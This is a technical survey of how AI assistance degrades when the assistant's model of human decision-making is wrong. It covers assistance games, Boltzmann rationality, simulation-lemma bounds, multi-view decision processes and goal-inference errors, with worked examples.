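# How robust AI assistance is to a wrong model of human decision-making

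## What an assistant's model of a person does, and how it can be wrong

In research on AI assistance, a human model is an assistant's description of how a person acts, given the situation, the person's goals and the assistant's own behaviour. A coding tool uses one to estimate whether a programmer will accept an edit, and a household robot uses one to infer why someone pushed its arm away. No human model is entirely right, because people forget, experiment, misjudge and ignore advice in ways that no formula fully captures. The practical question is how large the error can grow before the help loses its value or leaves the person worse off than they would have been alone.

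### Decisions over time, with a goal that only one side knows

Most of the theory starts from the Markov decision process, or MDP, a model of step-by-step decisions. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, sets out the standard ingredients: a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities $T(s' \mid s, a)$ for the next state given the current state and action, a reward $R(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The state contains everything about the present situation that bears on what happens next. A policy is a rule that assigns to each state an action, or a probability for each action. Following a policy yields a stream of rewards, and the discounted return adds them up with less weight on the later ones:

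$$R(s_0,a_0)+\gamma R(s_1,a_1)+\gamma^2 R(s_2,a_2)+\cdots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now counts for about 0.35. Because chance affects the outcome, a planner maximises the expected return, which is the average return over all possible outcomes. The usual method works backwards from the end. The value of an action, written $Q(s,a)$, is its immediate reward plus $\gamma$ times the average value of the states it may lead to. The best policy takes the action with the highest $Q$ in each state.

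An assistance game puts two decision-makers into this setting. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined it as a game in which a person and a robot both act, the next state depends on both actions, and both receive the same reward $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$. The parameter $\theta$ stands for the person's goal, which only the person observes. The robot starts with a probability for each possible goal. The shared reward is the person's own, so a robot that learns from someone's morning routine that they like coffee should bring them coffee rather than trying to get coffee for itself.

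Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built a large example in the video game Minecraft, where $\theta$ is one of more than $10^{400}$ possible house plans. The person and the assistant both gain a point whenever either of them correctly places or removes a block, and both lose a point for each mistake. The person can see the plan, but the assistant sees only the building site and what the person does there.

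### The person as part of the environment

In a game, the best action for one player depends on what the other will do. That difficulty disappears for the assistant once its designers fix the human's policy, $h(a^H \mid s, \theta)$, the probability of each human action in each state under each goal. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, described the step for an assistant that knows the goal. The assistant acts, the person then acts according to $h$, and the planner can treat the two moves as one transition. For players who move at the same time, the combined transition is

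$$T_h(s' \mid s, a^R; \theta) = \sum_{a^H} h(a^H \mid s, \theta)\, T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R).$$

In the equation, the person is now part of the environment, as a slippery floor or a gust of wind would be, so the problem is an ordinary MDP over the assistant's actions.

An assistant that does not know the person's goal, $\theta$, faces a partially observed MDP (POMDP), in which the planner cannot see part of the state, here $\theta$. It plans with a belief, which is a probability distribution over goals, and updates that belief after each human action. Laidlaw and colleagues call this problem an assistance POMDP and credit the equivalence to a 2020 result by Shah and colleagues. Fern and colleagues proved that solving it exactly is PSPACE-complete even when the physical environment is deterministic. Computer scientists believe that such problems have no efficient general algorithm.

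Fern and colleagues state that the reduction does not require the person's policy to be optimal in any sense, so a clumsy or forgetful person causes no trouble as long as $h$ describes those flaws. If $h$ is wrong, then so is $T_h$, and the assistant may perfectly solve a planning problem that differs from the one it actually faces.

The reduction assumes that $h$ stays fixed while the assistant changes its plans. This is why Hadfield-Menell and colleagues objected to treating the human as part of the environment. They proved that the best joint policy does not, in general, have the person act as an expert would alone, since a person who knows that a robot is watching has an incentive to teach it. People also learn. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier methods for learning about a person's mistakes all assume a human policy that is constant over time.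 A designer can fix some of this by letting $h$ depend on the history of the interaction as well as the current state. But if the person reasons about the assistant's whole strategy and adapts to it, the problem has to be modeled as a game again.

### Two jobs for one model

The assistant uses $h$, its model of the person, in two ways. When planning, it uses $h$ to predict what the person will do next given their goal. When inferring the goal from an observed action, it uses Bayesian updating to reweight each candidate goal by the probability $h$ gave that action under that goal. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) describes the same dual role from the person's side, where every action both earns reward and signals what the person wants.

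Suppose a coding assistant proposes a sweeping rewrite of a program and the programmer declines. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, model the probability of acceptance as

$$P(\text{accept}) = \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta V - \rho\, g(d)]\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped logistic function, $\Delta V$ is how much better the programmer finds the new version, $d$ is how far it departs from the old one, and $\rho\,g(d)$ is a penalty for the effort of checking it. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how sharply the answer depends on the balance. An assistant whose model lacks the penalty makes two separate mistakes. It expects acceptance and wastes a turn. Then it takes the refusal as evidence that the programmer disliked the content, when the programmer may simply have had no time to read four hundred changed lines.

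Some systems predict actions and infer goals separately. The neural network of Laidlaw and colleagues has one output for the person's next action and another for their goal, so either can fail while the other works. Interpreting an action also depends on whether the person is taking the assistant into account, which the action itself does not reveal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, contrast a human who works as if the robot were absent with one who chooses actions partly for what the robot will conclude from them. Both can place the same block in the same spot but mean different things by it.

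### Boltzmann rationality and KL divergence

Designers still have to give $h$ a form, and the commonest choice by far is Boltzmann rationality:

$$h(a \mid s, \theta) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, Q(s,a;\theta)\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(\beta\, Q(s,a';\theta)\big)}.$$

The probability that the person picks an action rises exponentially with the action's return, and the rationality coefficient $\beta$ sets how steeply. At $\beta = 0$ the person chooses uniformly at random, and as $\beta$ grows without limit the person always picks the best action. If one action's return is one unit higher than another's, the person is about 2.7 times as likely to pick it at $\beta = 1$ and about 20 times as likely at $\beta = 3$.

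*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) derived the formula for someone who settles for good enough, meaning that their average reward falls short of the best possible by a fixed amount. The formula gives the maximum-entropy distribution for that shortfall, which is the one that assumes the least else about how the person chooses. A larger shortfall corresponds to a lower $\beta$.

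A second derivation needs a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The standard one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_a p(a) \log \frac{p(a)}{q(a)}.$$

The KL divergence of $p$ from $q$ is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. Zhu and colleagues model a person who has default habits $q$ and finds it hard to depart from them. The person chooses the action probabilities $p$ that maximise expected utility minus $1/\beta$ times this divergence. The solution is $q(a)$ multiplied by $\exp(\beta\,U(a))$, where $U(a)$ is the utility of action $a$, and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. When the habits favour no action over another, this is the same as Boltzmann rationality.

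KL divergence can also measure error in the human model, but the order of its arguments matters. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) puts the real person first and the model second. The divergence is then infinite if the person ever does something the model treats as impossible, so a model can have a small error only if it gives some probability to everything the person does. The paper uses both the largest divergence over all states and goals and the average divergence over the states the person visits while pursuing their real goal.

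Boltzmann rationality describes people rather badly in the Minecraft task. Laidlaw and colleagues scored several human models by cross-entropy (lower is better), which is KL divergence plus a quantity that depends only on the people, so the difference between two models' scores is the difference in their KL divergence. On people who built alone, a model that approximates Boltzmann rationality scored 12.23, and a model that imitates recorded human play scored 1.89. The near-Boltzmann model was also far too good at building. It had finished 79% of the house after three minutes, compared with 25% for the human subjects. The imitation model was too slow and finished only 9%, because its small mistakes accumulated. A hybrid of imitation and planning did best overall, scoring 1.98 and building at roughly human speed. The recordings came from only five people, and the comparison included only one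 near-Boltzmann model, so some of its failure may come from a poor choice of $\beta$. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that the Boltzmann form itself is at fault and that richer models of how people reason are needed.

### A two-step example

Dieckow and Murena (2026), in *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, give an example small enough to work out by hand. At the first state, going left earns a reward of 0.5 and ends the task. Going right earns nothing and leads to a second state, where going left earns −1 and going right earns +1. With no discounting, the best plan is to go right twice, for a return of 1.

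The person is inexperienced. Alone, they go left at the first state and collect 0.5, which is their unassisted return. If they reached the second state, they would choose at random.

The assistant cannot act. It can only make suggestions, and it always suggests right, which is the correct move for the task in both states. At each step the person follows the suggestion with probability $\alpha$, the adherence level, and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. Working backwards, at the second state they follow with probability $\alpha$ and get +1, and otherwise choose at random and get 0 on average, so that state is worth $\alpha$. At the first state they follow with probability $\alpha$ and reach a state worth $\alpha$, and otherwise go left for 0.5. The expected return is therefore

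$$V(\alpha) = 0.5\,(1-\alpha) + \alpha^2.$$

The difference between $V$ and the unassisted return is $\alpha(\alpha - 0.5)$, so the advice helps only if $\alpha$ exceeds 0.5 and does harm below that level. The slope of $V$, $2\alpha - 0.5$, is zero at $\alpha = 0.25$, so the harm is greatest there, with a return of 0.4375.

| Adherence level α | Expected return | Change from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
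| 0.25 | 0.4375 | −0.0625 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.6875 | +0.1875 |
| 1 | 1 | +0.5 |

The assistant knows the task perfectly, but it wrongly plans as though the person would carry out the whole plan. A person who follows advice inconsistently may take the first piece of advice, giving up a safe return of 0.5, and then ignore the second. An assistant that knew $\alpha$ and the person's habits would suggest left first whenever $\alpha$ was below 0.5. Dieckow and Murena prove more generally that optimal advice under the correct model of the person never lowers their return below what they would get alone.

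Records of the person working alone would not help much here, because alone the person never visits the second state. Hong and colleagues' visit-weighted average would give a model zero error if it were right about the first state and completely wrong about the second. That is reasonable for their purpose of inferring goals from past behaviour, but it misses errors that matter for advice, because the advice itself leads people into states where nobody has observed them.

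The example also shows how an assistant can misinterpret a person's actions. Suppose the assistant uses a Boltzmann model with $\beta = 10$ and assumes the person will choose well at the second state. Right is then worth 1 and left 0.5, so the model gives left a probability of 0.7%. When the person goes left, the assistant has strong grounds to conclude that they want something other than these rewards. But someone who expects to choose at random at the second state should value right at 0. A model that allows for this, with the same goal and the same $\beta$, gives left a probability of 99.3%. The KL divergence from the real person, who always goes left, is about 5.0 for the first model and 0.007 for the second.

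### Noise, unknown parameters and misspecification

*Limited or Biased* (2022) divides human departures from the best choice into random errors and systematic deviations. A model can be correct even when the person it describes makes random errors. If someone tosses a coin at the second state, an $h$ that gives each direction probability one half describes them fully. The assistant cannot predict any single toss, but it gets the average right, and expected return depends only on that average. Random error causes harm when the model includes the wrong amount of it or puts it in the wrong place.

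The assistant may instead have the right family of models but not know which member of it describes the person. In the two-step example, some value of $\alpha$ describes the person exactly, and the assistant can narrow it down by observing them. The parameter may be psychological. In *More Than Irrational* (2025), the assistant maintains a belief about the user's cognitive limits and uses it to decide whether to suggest an action or remind the user of something they saw earlier. If an assistant has to act before it has learned enough, it can plan against an ambiguity set, a collection of human models that it cannot yet rule out.

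A model is misspecified when no setting of its parameters describes the real person. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) gives a strict definition, under which the true process lies outside the closure of the model class, so no sequence of models from the class comes arbitrarily close to it. For example, someone who follows the first suggestion with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.1 has an expected return of 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.14, under the always-right advice. With a single constant $\alpha$ the return cannot fall below 0.4375, so an assistant that considered every possible value of $\alpha$ would still underestimate the harm. Dieckow and Murena's more general definition lets adherence depend on the whole history. A model of that kind can describe this person, but an assistant using it would have far more to learn.

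Systematic biases easily lead to misspecified models. *Human irrationality* (2021) builds simulated people by changing one part of the planning calculation, such as the discount factor for short-sightedness or the transition probabilities for optimism. Some of these people act completely consistently, but an assistant that can adjust only $\beta$ in its model can mistake their behaviour for randomness. The person in the two-step example always goes left. If the assistant assumes good play at the second state and fits $\beta$ to this behaviour, the best fit is $\beta = 0$, a person who chooses at random. Even with this fit, the KL divergence stays at 0.69 however much data the assistant has.

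An assistant can also misjudge people who are still finding out what they like. Hadfield-Menell describes someone trying the different drinks on a new coffee machine. A robot that assumes they already know their taste will misread the experiments as preferences. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) tested this in simulation, with people who learn by trial and error which of several options gives the highest reward. It found that help from an assistant that treated these learners as noisily optimal choosers could leave them worse off than no help.

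The assistant's list of possible goals can also be incomplete. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) consider a robot arm carrying a cup, whose user keeps pushing it down towards the table. The robot's candidate goals do not include staying close to the table. Standard methods pick the candidate that best explains the pushes without checking whether it explains them well. Bobu and colleagues have the robot estimate $\beta$ together with the goal and treat a low value under every candidate as a sign that the right goal is missing. This sign is unreliable, as they acknowledge, because a wrong goal can explain a few pushes tolerably well, and what it leaves unexplained then looks like slight noise. They expect this problem to get worse as the list of goals grows richer, since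 some goal on the list will then explain each push, and only a long record of varied corrections would show that no single goal explains them all.

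## How errors in predicting a person's actions reduce the value of help

Even if an assistant knows what the person wants and how the physical world works, small errors in predicting what the person will do can make its help much less valuable. A wrong prediction about one action leaves the assistant in a situation it had not planned for, and every later step starts from that situation.

### How small errors accumulate

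Let $\hat h$ be the assistant's human model and $h$ the person's real policy. Treating each in turn as part of the environment gives two sets of transition probabilities, $T_{\hat h}$ and $T_h$. The per-step error $\varepsilon$ is the largest total difference between them:

$$\varepsilon = \max_{s,\,a^R} \sum_{s'} \big| T_{\hat h}(s' \mid s, a^R) - T_h(s' \mid s, a^R) \big|.$$

If the model predicts that a driver always brakes at a crossing, but the driver forgets 2.5% of the time, then $\varepsilon$ is at most 0.05. The sum counts both the 2.5% missing from braking and the 2.5% added to not braking.

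We assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and depend only on the state. The largest possible return is then $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 at $\gamma = 0.9$. We fix one plan for the assistant and run the predicted and real courses of events side by side from the same starting state.

1. At each step, the two courses part with probability at most $\varepsilon/2$.
2. After $t$ steps they are still together with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon/2)^t$, so they have parted with probability at most $1-(1-\varepsilon/2)^t$, which is never more than $t\varepsilon/2$.
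3. While they are together they earn the same reward, and once apart they differ by at most 1. The expected rewards at step $t$ therefore differ by at most $t\varepsilon/2$.
4. Discounting these differences and adding them up gives

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \frac{t\,\varepsilon}{2} = \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon}{2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

This is the simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning. One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ comes from the number of steps at which a mistake can occur, and the other from the number of steps over which each mistake continues to reduce the reward. At $\gamma = 0.9$, both are about ten.

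The shortcut in step 2 overcounts, because it keeps adding error after the two courses have almost certainly parted. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, keep the exact expression and get

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon/2)}.$$

They also give a pair of two-state problems that attains the bound exactly. In one problem, a state gives a reward of 1 at every step forever. In the other, that state has a chance of $\varepsilon/2$ at each step of moving to a state that gives no reward. At $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the two returns differ by 1.84, while the simulation lemma gives a bound of 2.25.

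This measures how much the assistant can misjudge the return of a single plan. The loss from choosing the wrong plan can be twice that error, because the assistant may overrate the plan it picks and underrate the one it should have picked.

### A person with mistaken beliefs

*Multi-View Decision Processes* (Dimitrakakis, Parkes and colleagues, 2017) studies a case where the assistant mispredicts a person's actions because the person has a wrong model of the world. For example, a driver who overestimates the risk of an accident may take back the wheel from a car that was driving well. A multi-view decision process is a game in which the players share a reward but disagree about the transition probabilities. Here the assistant's probabilities, $\mu_1$, are correct and the person's, $\mu_2$, are wrong. The assistant commits to a policy, and the person sees it and then does whatever is best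 according to $\mu_2$.

An assistant that assumes the person's beliefs are correct will compute the best joint policy and expect the person to play their half of it. Dimitrakakis and colleagues proved that its loss compared with that joint policy is at most

$$\frac{2\gamma\,\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|_1}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|_1$ is the largest total difference between the two sets of transition probabilities, over all states and joint actions. The 2 appears for the reason given above, except that here the person does the misjudging. They may overrate their own response and underrate the one the assistant was counting on. (The conference proceedings version prints the bound without the $\gamma$ in the numerator, which makes it slightly larger.)

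At $\gamma = 0.9$, a difference of 0.05 gives a bound of 9, which guarantees almost nothing because the maximum is 10. A difference of 0.01 gives 1.8. The loss is again the sum of two misjudged returns, so twice Lobel and Parr's expression is also a valid bound. It gives 3.67 and 0.86 for the same differences.

An example shows how much of this can happen. A driver earns 1 for every step on the road and nothing after a breakdown. Lane A never causes a breakdown, and lane B causes one with probability 5% per step. The driver believes the risk is 2.5% in both, so the difference in beliefs is 0.05, and the driver sees no reason to prefer A. If they settle on B, their expected return is 6.90 instead of 10, a loss of 3.10. The last column of the table gives the loss in this example for other values, with a breakdown probability of $\varepsilon$ in lane B and a believed risk of $\varepsilon/2$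 in both lanes.

| γ | Difference in beliefs (ε) | Largest possible return | Bound of Dimitrakakis and colleagues | Twice Lobel and Parr's bound | Loss in the lane example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 10 | 1.8 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 10 | 9 | 3.67 | 3.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 10 | 36 | 9.47 | 6.43 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 100 | 198 | 66.2 | 49.7 |

For small errors, the last two columns are nearly equal. The 2017 bound is therefore about twice as large as it needs to be, but it does need the square in the denominator. With a long enough horizon, a 1% difference in beliefs can eliminate half of the possible gain.

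### Influence

The bound above takes no account of whether the person's actions matter much. Dimitrakakis and colleagues capture this with influence. The person's influence in a state, $I(s)$, is the largest total change in the next-state probabilities that they can cause by switching from one action to another. If $\bar h$ is the response the assistant was counting on and $h$ is what the person actually does, the loss is at most

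$$\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\; \max_s\; \|h(\cdot \mid s)-\bar h(\cdot \mid s)\|_1\, I(s).$$

This bound is zero if a person responds as hoped, even if their beliefs are very wrong. A person may also do the opposite of what was hoped in a state where it makes little difference. If the influence is 0.01 and the response is completely different from the one hoped for, which counts as a distance of 2, the bound at $\gamma = 0.9$ is 1.8, whatever the person believes.

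The refinement does not always help. In the lane example, a small error in belief completely flips the driver's choice, so the distance between responses is 2. With an influence of 0.1, the refined bound is 18, compared with 9 from the cruder formula and a true loss of 3.10. In practice, one would compute both bounds and keep the smaller.

*Towards Deployment of Robust AI Agents for Human-Machine Partnerships* (Ghosh, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2019) applies the same idea to an assistant that misjudges what type of user it has. If the KL divergence between the real and the assumed user's policy is at most $D$ in every state, and rewards are at most 1, the loss is at most $I\sqrt{2D}/(1-\gamma)^2$, plus a term for any error about the user's rewards. Because of the square root, the bound can be large even when the model is accurate. The better of the two Boltzmann models in the two-step example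 was off by a KL divergence of only 0.007. For a user with influence $I = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, an error of that size gives a bound of more than 11, although total reward can't exceed 10.

The person's behaviour may also change over time. *Learning to Collaborate in Markov Decision Processes* (Radanovic, Devidze and colleagues, 2019) assumes only a limit on how much the person's policy shifts from one episode to the next, not that the assistant knows how the person behaves. Its algorithms bring the assistant's average regret towards zero if those shifts shrink over time. The paper also shows that achieving this when the shifts do not shrink is computationally intractable under a standard hardness assumption.

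### Intervention games

Dimitrakakis and colleagues tested their theory in two simulated games where the assistant controls a system and the person can override it but incurs a penalty for doing so. Each game ran for 100 steps with a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.95$. In the driving game, faster lanes carried more risk, and the simulated human overestimated the probability of an accident by up to a factor of 50. In the second game, the players searched a 5 × 5 grid for food while maintaining a shelter that could collapse, and the human overestimated the chance that things would go wrong.

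The general bound is uninformative at these settings. With $\gamma = 0.95$, it exceeds the largest possible return, about 20, once the beliefs differ by 0.027. The difference is already larger than that for a driver who estimates a 0.1% accident risk at 2.5%.

The experiments compared assistants that knew the human's mistaken beliefs with a naive one that assumed those beliefs were correct. The informed assistants did considerably better in both games. An informed assistant finds its policy by working backwards from the last step. For each action the human might take, it looks for the best policy under which the human would choose that action, then keeps the best of these policies.

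When the penalty for overriding was small, the naive assistant produced a lower return than giving full control, without penalty, to a human with mistaken beliefs. This happened because the human kept correcting the assistant and incurred a penalty each time. Larger penalties brought the assisted results closer to the joint optimum because the human intervened less often. The simulated humans were programs that planned perfectly from wrong beliefs. Real drivers presumably also make planning errors, which these simulations don't test.

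### Newer bounds for planning with a wrong partner model

Work since 2025 has mostly kept the same dependence on the horizon. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) cites Lobel and Parr for the view that this dependence is inherent and suggests that improvement has to come from training models differently.

Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, consider an agent doing a task of $T$ steps with partners it has never met. If the real partner's action probabilities differ in total by less than $\varepsilon$ from those of a partner the agent trained with, the agent's return changes by less than $\varepsilon T^2/2$ times the largest reward, and its regret by less than twice that. They do not claim that these bounds are tight. For ten steps, $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and rewards between 0 and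 1, their bound on the change in return is 2.5, while the finite-horizon version of Lobel and Parr's bound is 1.28.

Their own experiment shows a much wider gap. They trained agents on a three-round prisoner's dilemma that pays at most 5 per round, then tested them with 512 new partners drawn at random within $\varepsilon = 0.5$ of the training partners. The formula allows the worst regret to rise by 22.5, although the whole game can pay at most 15. The worst regret measured for an agent trained to do best against the average partner rose from 4.97 to 5.63. The test understates the possible rise because randomly drawn partners are unlikely to include the worst one, but probably not by the factor of roughly thirty that separates the measured rise from the formula's.

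Wang, Fang and Zhang (2025), in *Heterogeneous Decision Making in Mixed Traffic*, bound the loss of an automated car that plans using predictions of a human driver's next moves. The bound is the sum of two terms. The first comes from the car's rough estimate of what happens after its planning horizon and shrinks as the horizon grows. The second comes from wrong predictions of the driver and grows with the horizon. Planning further ahead therefore improves the bound up to a point and then worsens it. In their formula for non-linear dynamics, a constant bias in the predictions builds up roughly with the square of the number of steps ahead, while unbiased noise builds up only in proportion to that number. Ten steps ahead, a bias contributes about seven times as much as noise of the same size in one dimension. They call their bound for the simpler linear case tight, but their lemma establishes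 only an upper bound.

In *Learning Equilibria from Data*, Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025) study the closest case to an assistant that learns its human model from recordings. They copy the players' policies from data, compute the best response to a copied policy, and ask how much that response gains or loses against the real player. Errors in the copied policy count in full in the states the response leads to and not at all elsewhere. If the response leads to states that the recordings never include, more recordings do not help. They prove that for any method that learns only from recordings, there is a game in which the loss stays constant even with infinitely many recordings. Their main results concern games where one player's gain is the other's loss, but the same difficulty arose in the two-step example, where recordings of the person alone never included the second state.

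### When an error changes the assistant's choice

All of these formulas describe the worst case their assumptions allow. In any particular problem, a wrong prediction reduces the value of help only if it changes what the assistant does.

In the two-step example the assistant should suggest right if the adherence level $\alpha$ is above 0.5, and otherwise left. Say it estimates $\alpha$ at 0.9 and the truth is 0.6. It expects a return of 0.86 and the person gets 0.56, so the forecast is badly off. But right is still the best advice, and the regret is zero. An estimate of 0.9 survives an overestimate of up to 0.4, whereas an estimate of 0.55 survives only 0.05. The tolerance is the distance from the estimate to the point where the best choice changes, and it can differ greatly between two people whom the assistant models equally well. (Larger problems can have many such thresholds.)

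Tolerance does not measure the size of the loss beyond that point. If the true $\alpha$ is 0.49 and the assistant suggests right, the person loses only about 0.005, and the loss never exceeds 0.0625. Errors in the other direction are worse here. If the assistant estimates $\alpha$ at 0.45, it will suggest left, the safe option, and the person forgoes 0.36 if the true $\alpha$ is 0.9.

The loss grows gradually in this example because the person's habits stay the same whatever the assistant plans. The loss can jump when the person chooses a response based on their own beliefs. In the lane example, a driver who believes A is even slightly safer than B loses nothing, while one who believes the reverse loses 3.10.

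For any problem, it is easy to calculate roughly how much prediction error the assistant can tolerate. Suppose its model estimates that the best plan's return exceeds the runner-up's by $m$, and its estimate of each plan's return is off by at most $e$. The choice is correct whenever $2e < m$, and otherwise the regret is at most $2e - m$. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a lead of 1 out of 10 is enough to guarantee the correct choice for any per-step error up to about 0.012. This tolerance is small, but the calculation assumes that the errors in the two plans' returns have opposite signs, which they often do not.

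*AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (2025) derives such margins for an assistant that chooses which feature of a problem to show a person who is still learning how much each feature matters. If the assistant misestimates the person's current weight on a feature by $\varepsilon$, its estimate of the feature's value at each step can be off by up to $2\varepsilon$ times the person's own error in that weight, plus $\varepsilon^2$. The same misestimate therefore matters more when the person is further from the truth. An estimate that was right at the start also goes out of date as the person learns.

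*Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) tested the idea directly with models of a physical environment. A planner had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal in a small grid world, using 55 models with different errors. Some models made errors about things that affected the task, such as the position of the key, and others about irrelevant moving objects. Total prediction error was only weakly related to success, with a rank correlation of −0.25, compared with −0.84 for error on the relevant things. Two models whose total errors differed by 1% succeeded 97% and 37% of the time. Noise in the relevant predictions did no harm until it was large enough to put an object in the wrong grid cell, and then success collapsed. Much of that sudden drop occurred because the planner rounded positions to whole cells, so errors in predicting people may not cause a similar drop. In a simulated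 assistance problem, *Human Decision-Making with AI Assistance under Correlated Features* (2026) found that an assistant with 10% errors in its inputs kept at least 98.4% of its performance on average.

Finding the exact tolerance can be hard. In *Flexible Near-Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty*, Song and Marrero (2026) compare the recommended plan with the best plan under the same plausible model, so that errors common to both cancel. They prove that when each state and action can have its own independent error, searching for a model under which the recommendations lose more than a set limit is NP-hard, even with one recommended action per state. An efficient general method is therefore unlikely, but safe approximations can be good enough in practice. In a case study of blood pressure treatment with uncertain forecasts of blood pressure and cholesterol, they calculated menus of treatments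 that keep the expected loss within 0.03 quality-adjusted life-years. These menus could offer a choice to 93.6% of the roughly 32 million adults with more than one admissible treatment. The guarantee holds for any sequence of choices from the menus, so the assistant doesn't need to predict which treatment a patient will prefer, as long as the patient picks one from the menu.

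## How a wrong human model distorts what the assistant infers about goals

So far we have assumed that the assistant knows what the person wants. Usually it has to infer this from the person's behavior, so an error in the human model can change the goal the assistant pursues as well as its predictions.

### Fitting a goal to behaviour

Researchers call this problem inverse reinforcement learning. The usual method is maximum likelihood. Given $n$ recorded choices $(s_t, a_t)$ and a human model $\hat h$, the assistant picks the goal that makes the recording most probable:

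$$\hat\theta = \arg\max_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log \hat h(a_t \mid s_t, \theta).$$

With plenty of data, $\hat\theta$ is the goal under which the model has the smallest KL divergence from the person's real behaviour. That divergence is zero at the true goal if the model is right, but fitting a wrong model shifts $\theta$ to compensate for the model's error.

Suppose a person can take a reward of 1 now or a reward of $\theta$ two steps later, and $\theta$ is really 2. Their choices are Boltzmann-rational with $\beta = 1$. But they are short-sighted, and use a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.7$ per step when 0.9 would reflect their long-run interests. The later reward feels worth 0.49 × 2 = 0.98 to them, so they pick it slightly less than half the time. An assistant that assumes $\gamma = 0.9$ infers from these choices that $0.81\,\hat\theta = 0.98$, which gives $\hat\theta = 1.21$.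 It concludes that the immediate reward is better for this person and helps them get it. The assistant's model fits the person's choices perfectly, so more data of the same kind would never reveal the mistake.

### An almost correct model with a badly wrong answer

Hong and colleagues asked whether a small KL divergence between person and model guarantees a small error in the inferred goal. In general it does not. They take any problem with continuous actions, any human model, any recording and any $\varepsilon > 0$. They then construct a person whose behaviour is within $\varepsilon$ of the model in every state and under every goal, but whose own goal the assistant gets badly wrong. The theorem puts the squared error above half the largest squared distance between two goals. (That constant is too high in general. If goals lie between 0 and 1 and the estimate is 0.5, the squared error cannot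 exceed 0.25. The construction does guarantee about a quarter.)

Their illustration is a single choice of a number $a$ between 0 and 1, with reward $a^\theta(1-a)^{1-\theta}$. A person with $\theta$ near 1 prefers high numbers, and one with $\theta$ near 0 prefers low ones. The assistant assumes Boltzmann rationality with $\beta = 1$ and sees one choice, 0.99. Under its model the probability density of that choice is 1.57 if $\theta$ is near 1 and 0.59 if $\theta$ is near 0, so it infers a value near 1. (The paper uses the choice 1 itself, where the reward is zero for every $\theta$ below 1. A number just below 1 avoids the problem.)

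The real person has a $\theta$ below 0.001 and follows the Boltzmann formula, except that their density is a billion times higher in a tiny interval around 0.99. If the interval is $10^{-12}$ wide, they land in it about once in 1,700 choices, and the KL divergence from the model is only 0.012. Anyone who knew about this quirk would read 0.99 as overwhelming evidence for a $\theta$ near 0, because the density there is about 590 million. The assistant doesn't know about the quirk, so its answer is wrong by almost the whole range.

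The general proof puts such a spike on every recorded action and makes the spikes narrower as $\varepsilon$ shrinks or the recording grows. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, since the quirks have to fall exactly on the recorded actions. They require each recorded action to be the person's most probable one, but that is a weak condition for continuous actions because a spike can be extremely high and still hold almost no probability. The person in the example would therefore rarely produce the recording that misleads the assistant.

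### When the error stays in proportion

The good news in the same paper depends on strong log-concavity. This means that the log-likelihood, as a function of $\theta$, curves downwards at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature $c$. Hong and colleagues proved that in this case

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat\theta - \theta\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(h(\cdot \mid s,\theta)\,\|\,\hat h(\cdot \mid s,\theta)\big)\Big],$$

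where the average on the right runs over the states the person visits. With enough data to ignore sampling error, the argument is short.

1. Let $D$ be the average KL divergence at the true goal. The fitted goal has a divergence of at most $D$, because the fit picks the smallest.
2. The average log-likelihood at $\hat\theta$ therefore exceeds the one at $\theta$ by at most $D$.
3. But $\hat\theta$ is the peak of a curve that falls by at least $c/2$ times the squared distance. So $\tfrac{c}{2}\|\hat\theta-\theta\|^2 \le D$.

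(The published proof takes a longer route and at one point treats an average as a KL divergence when it is not one. The argument here gives the same bound and needs log-concavity only for the assistant's model.)

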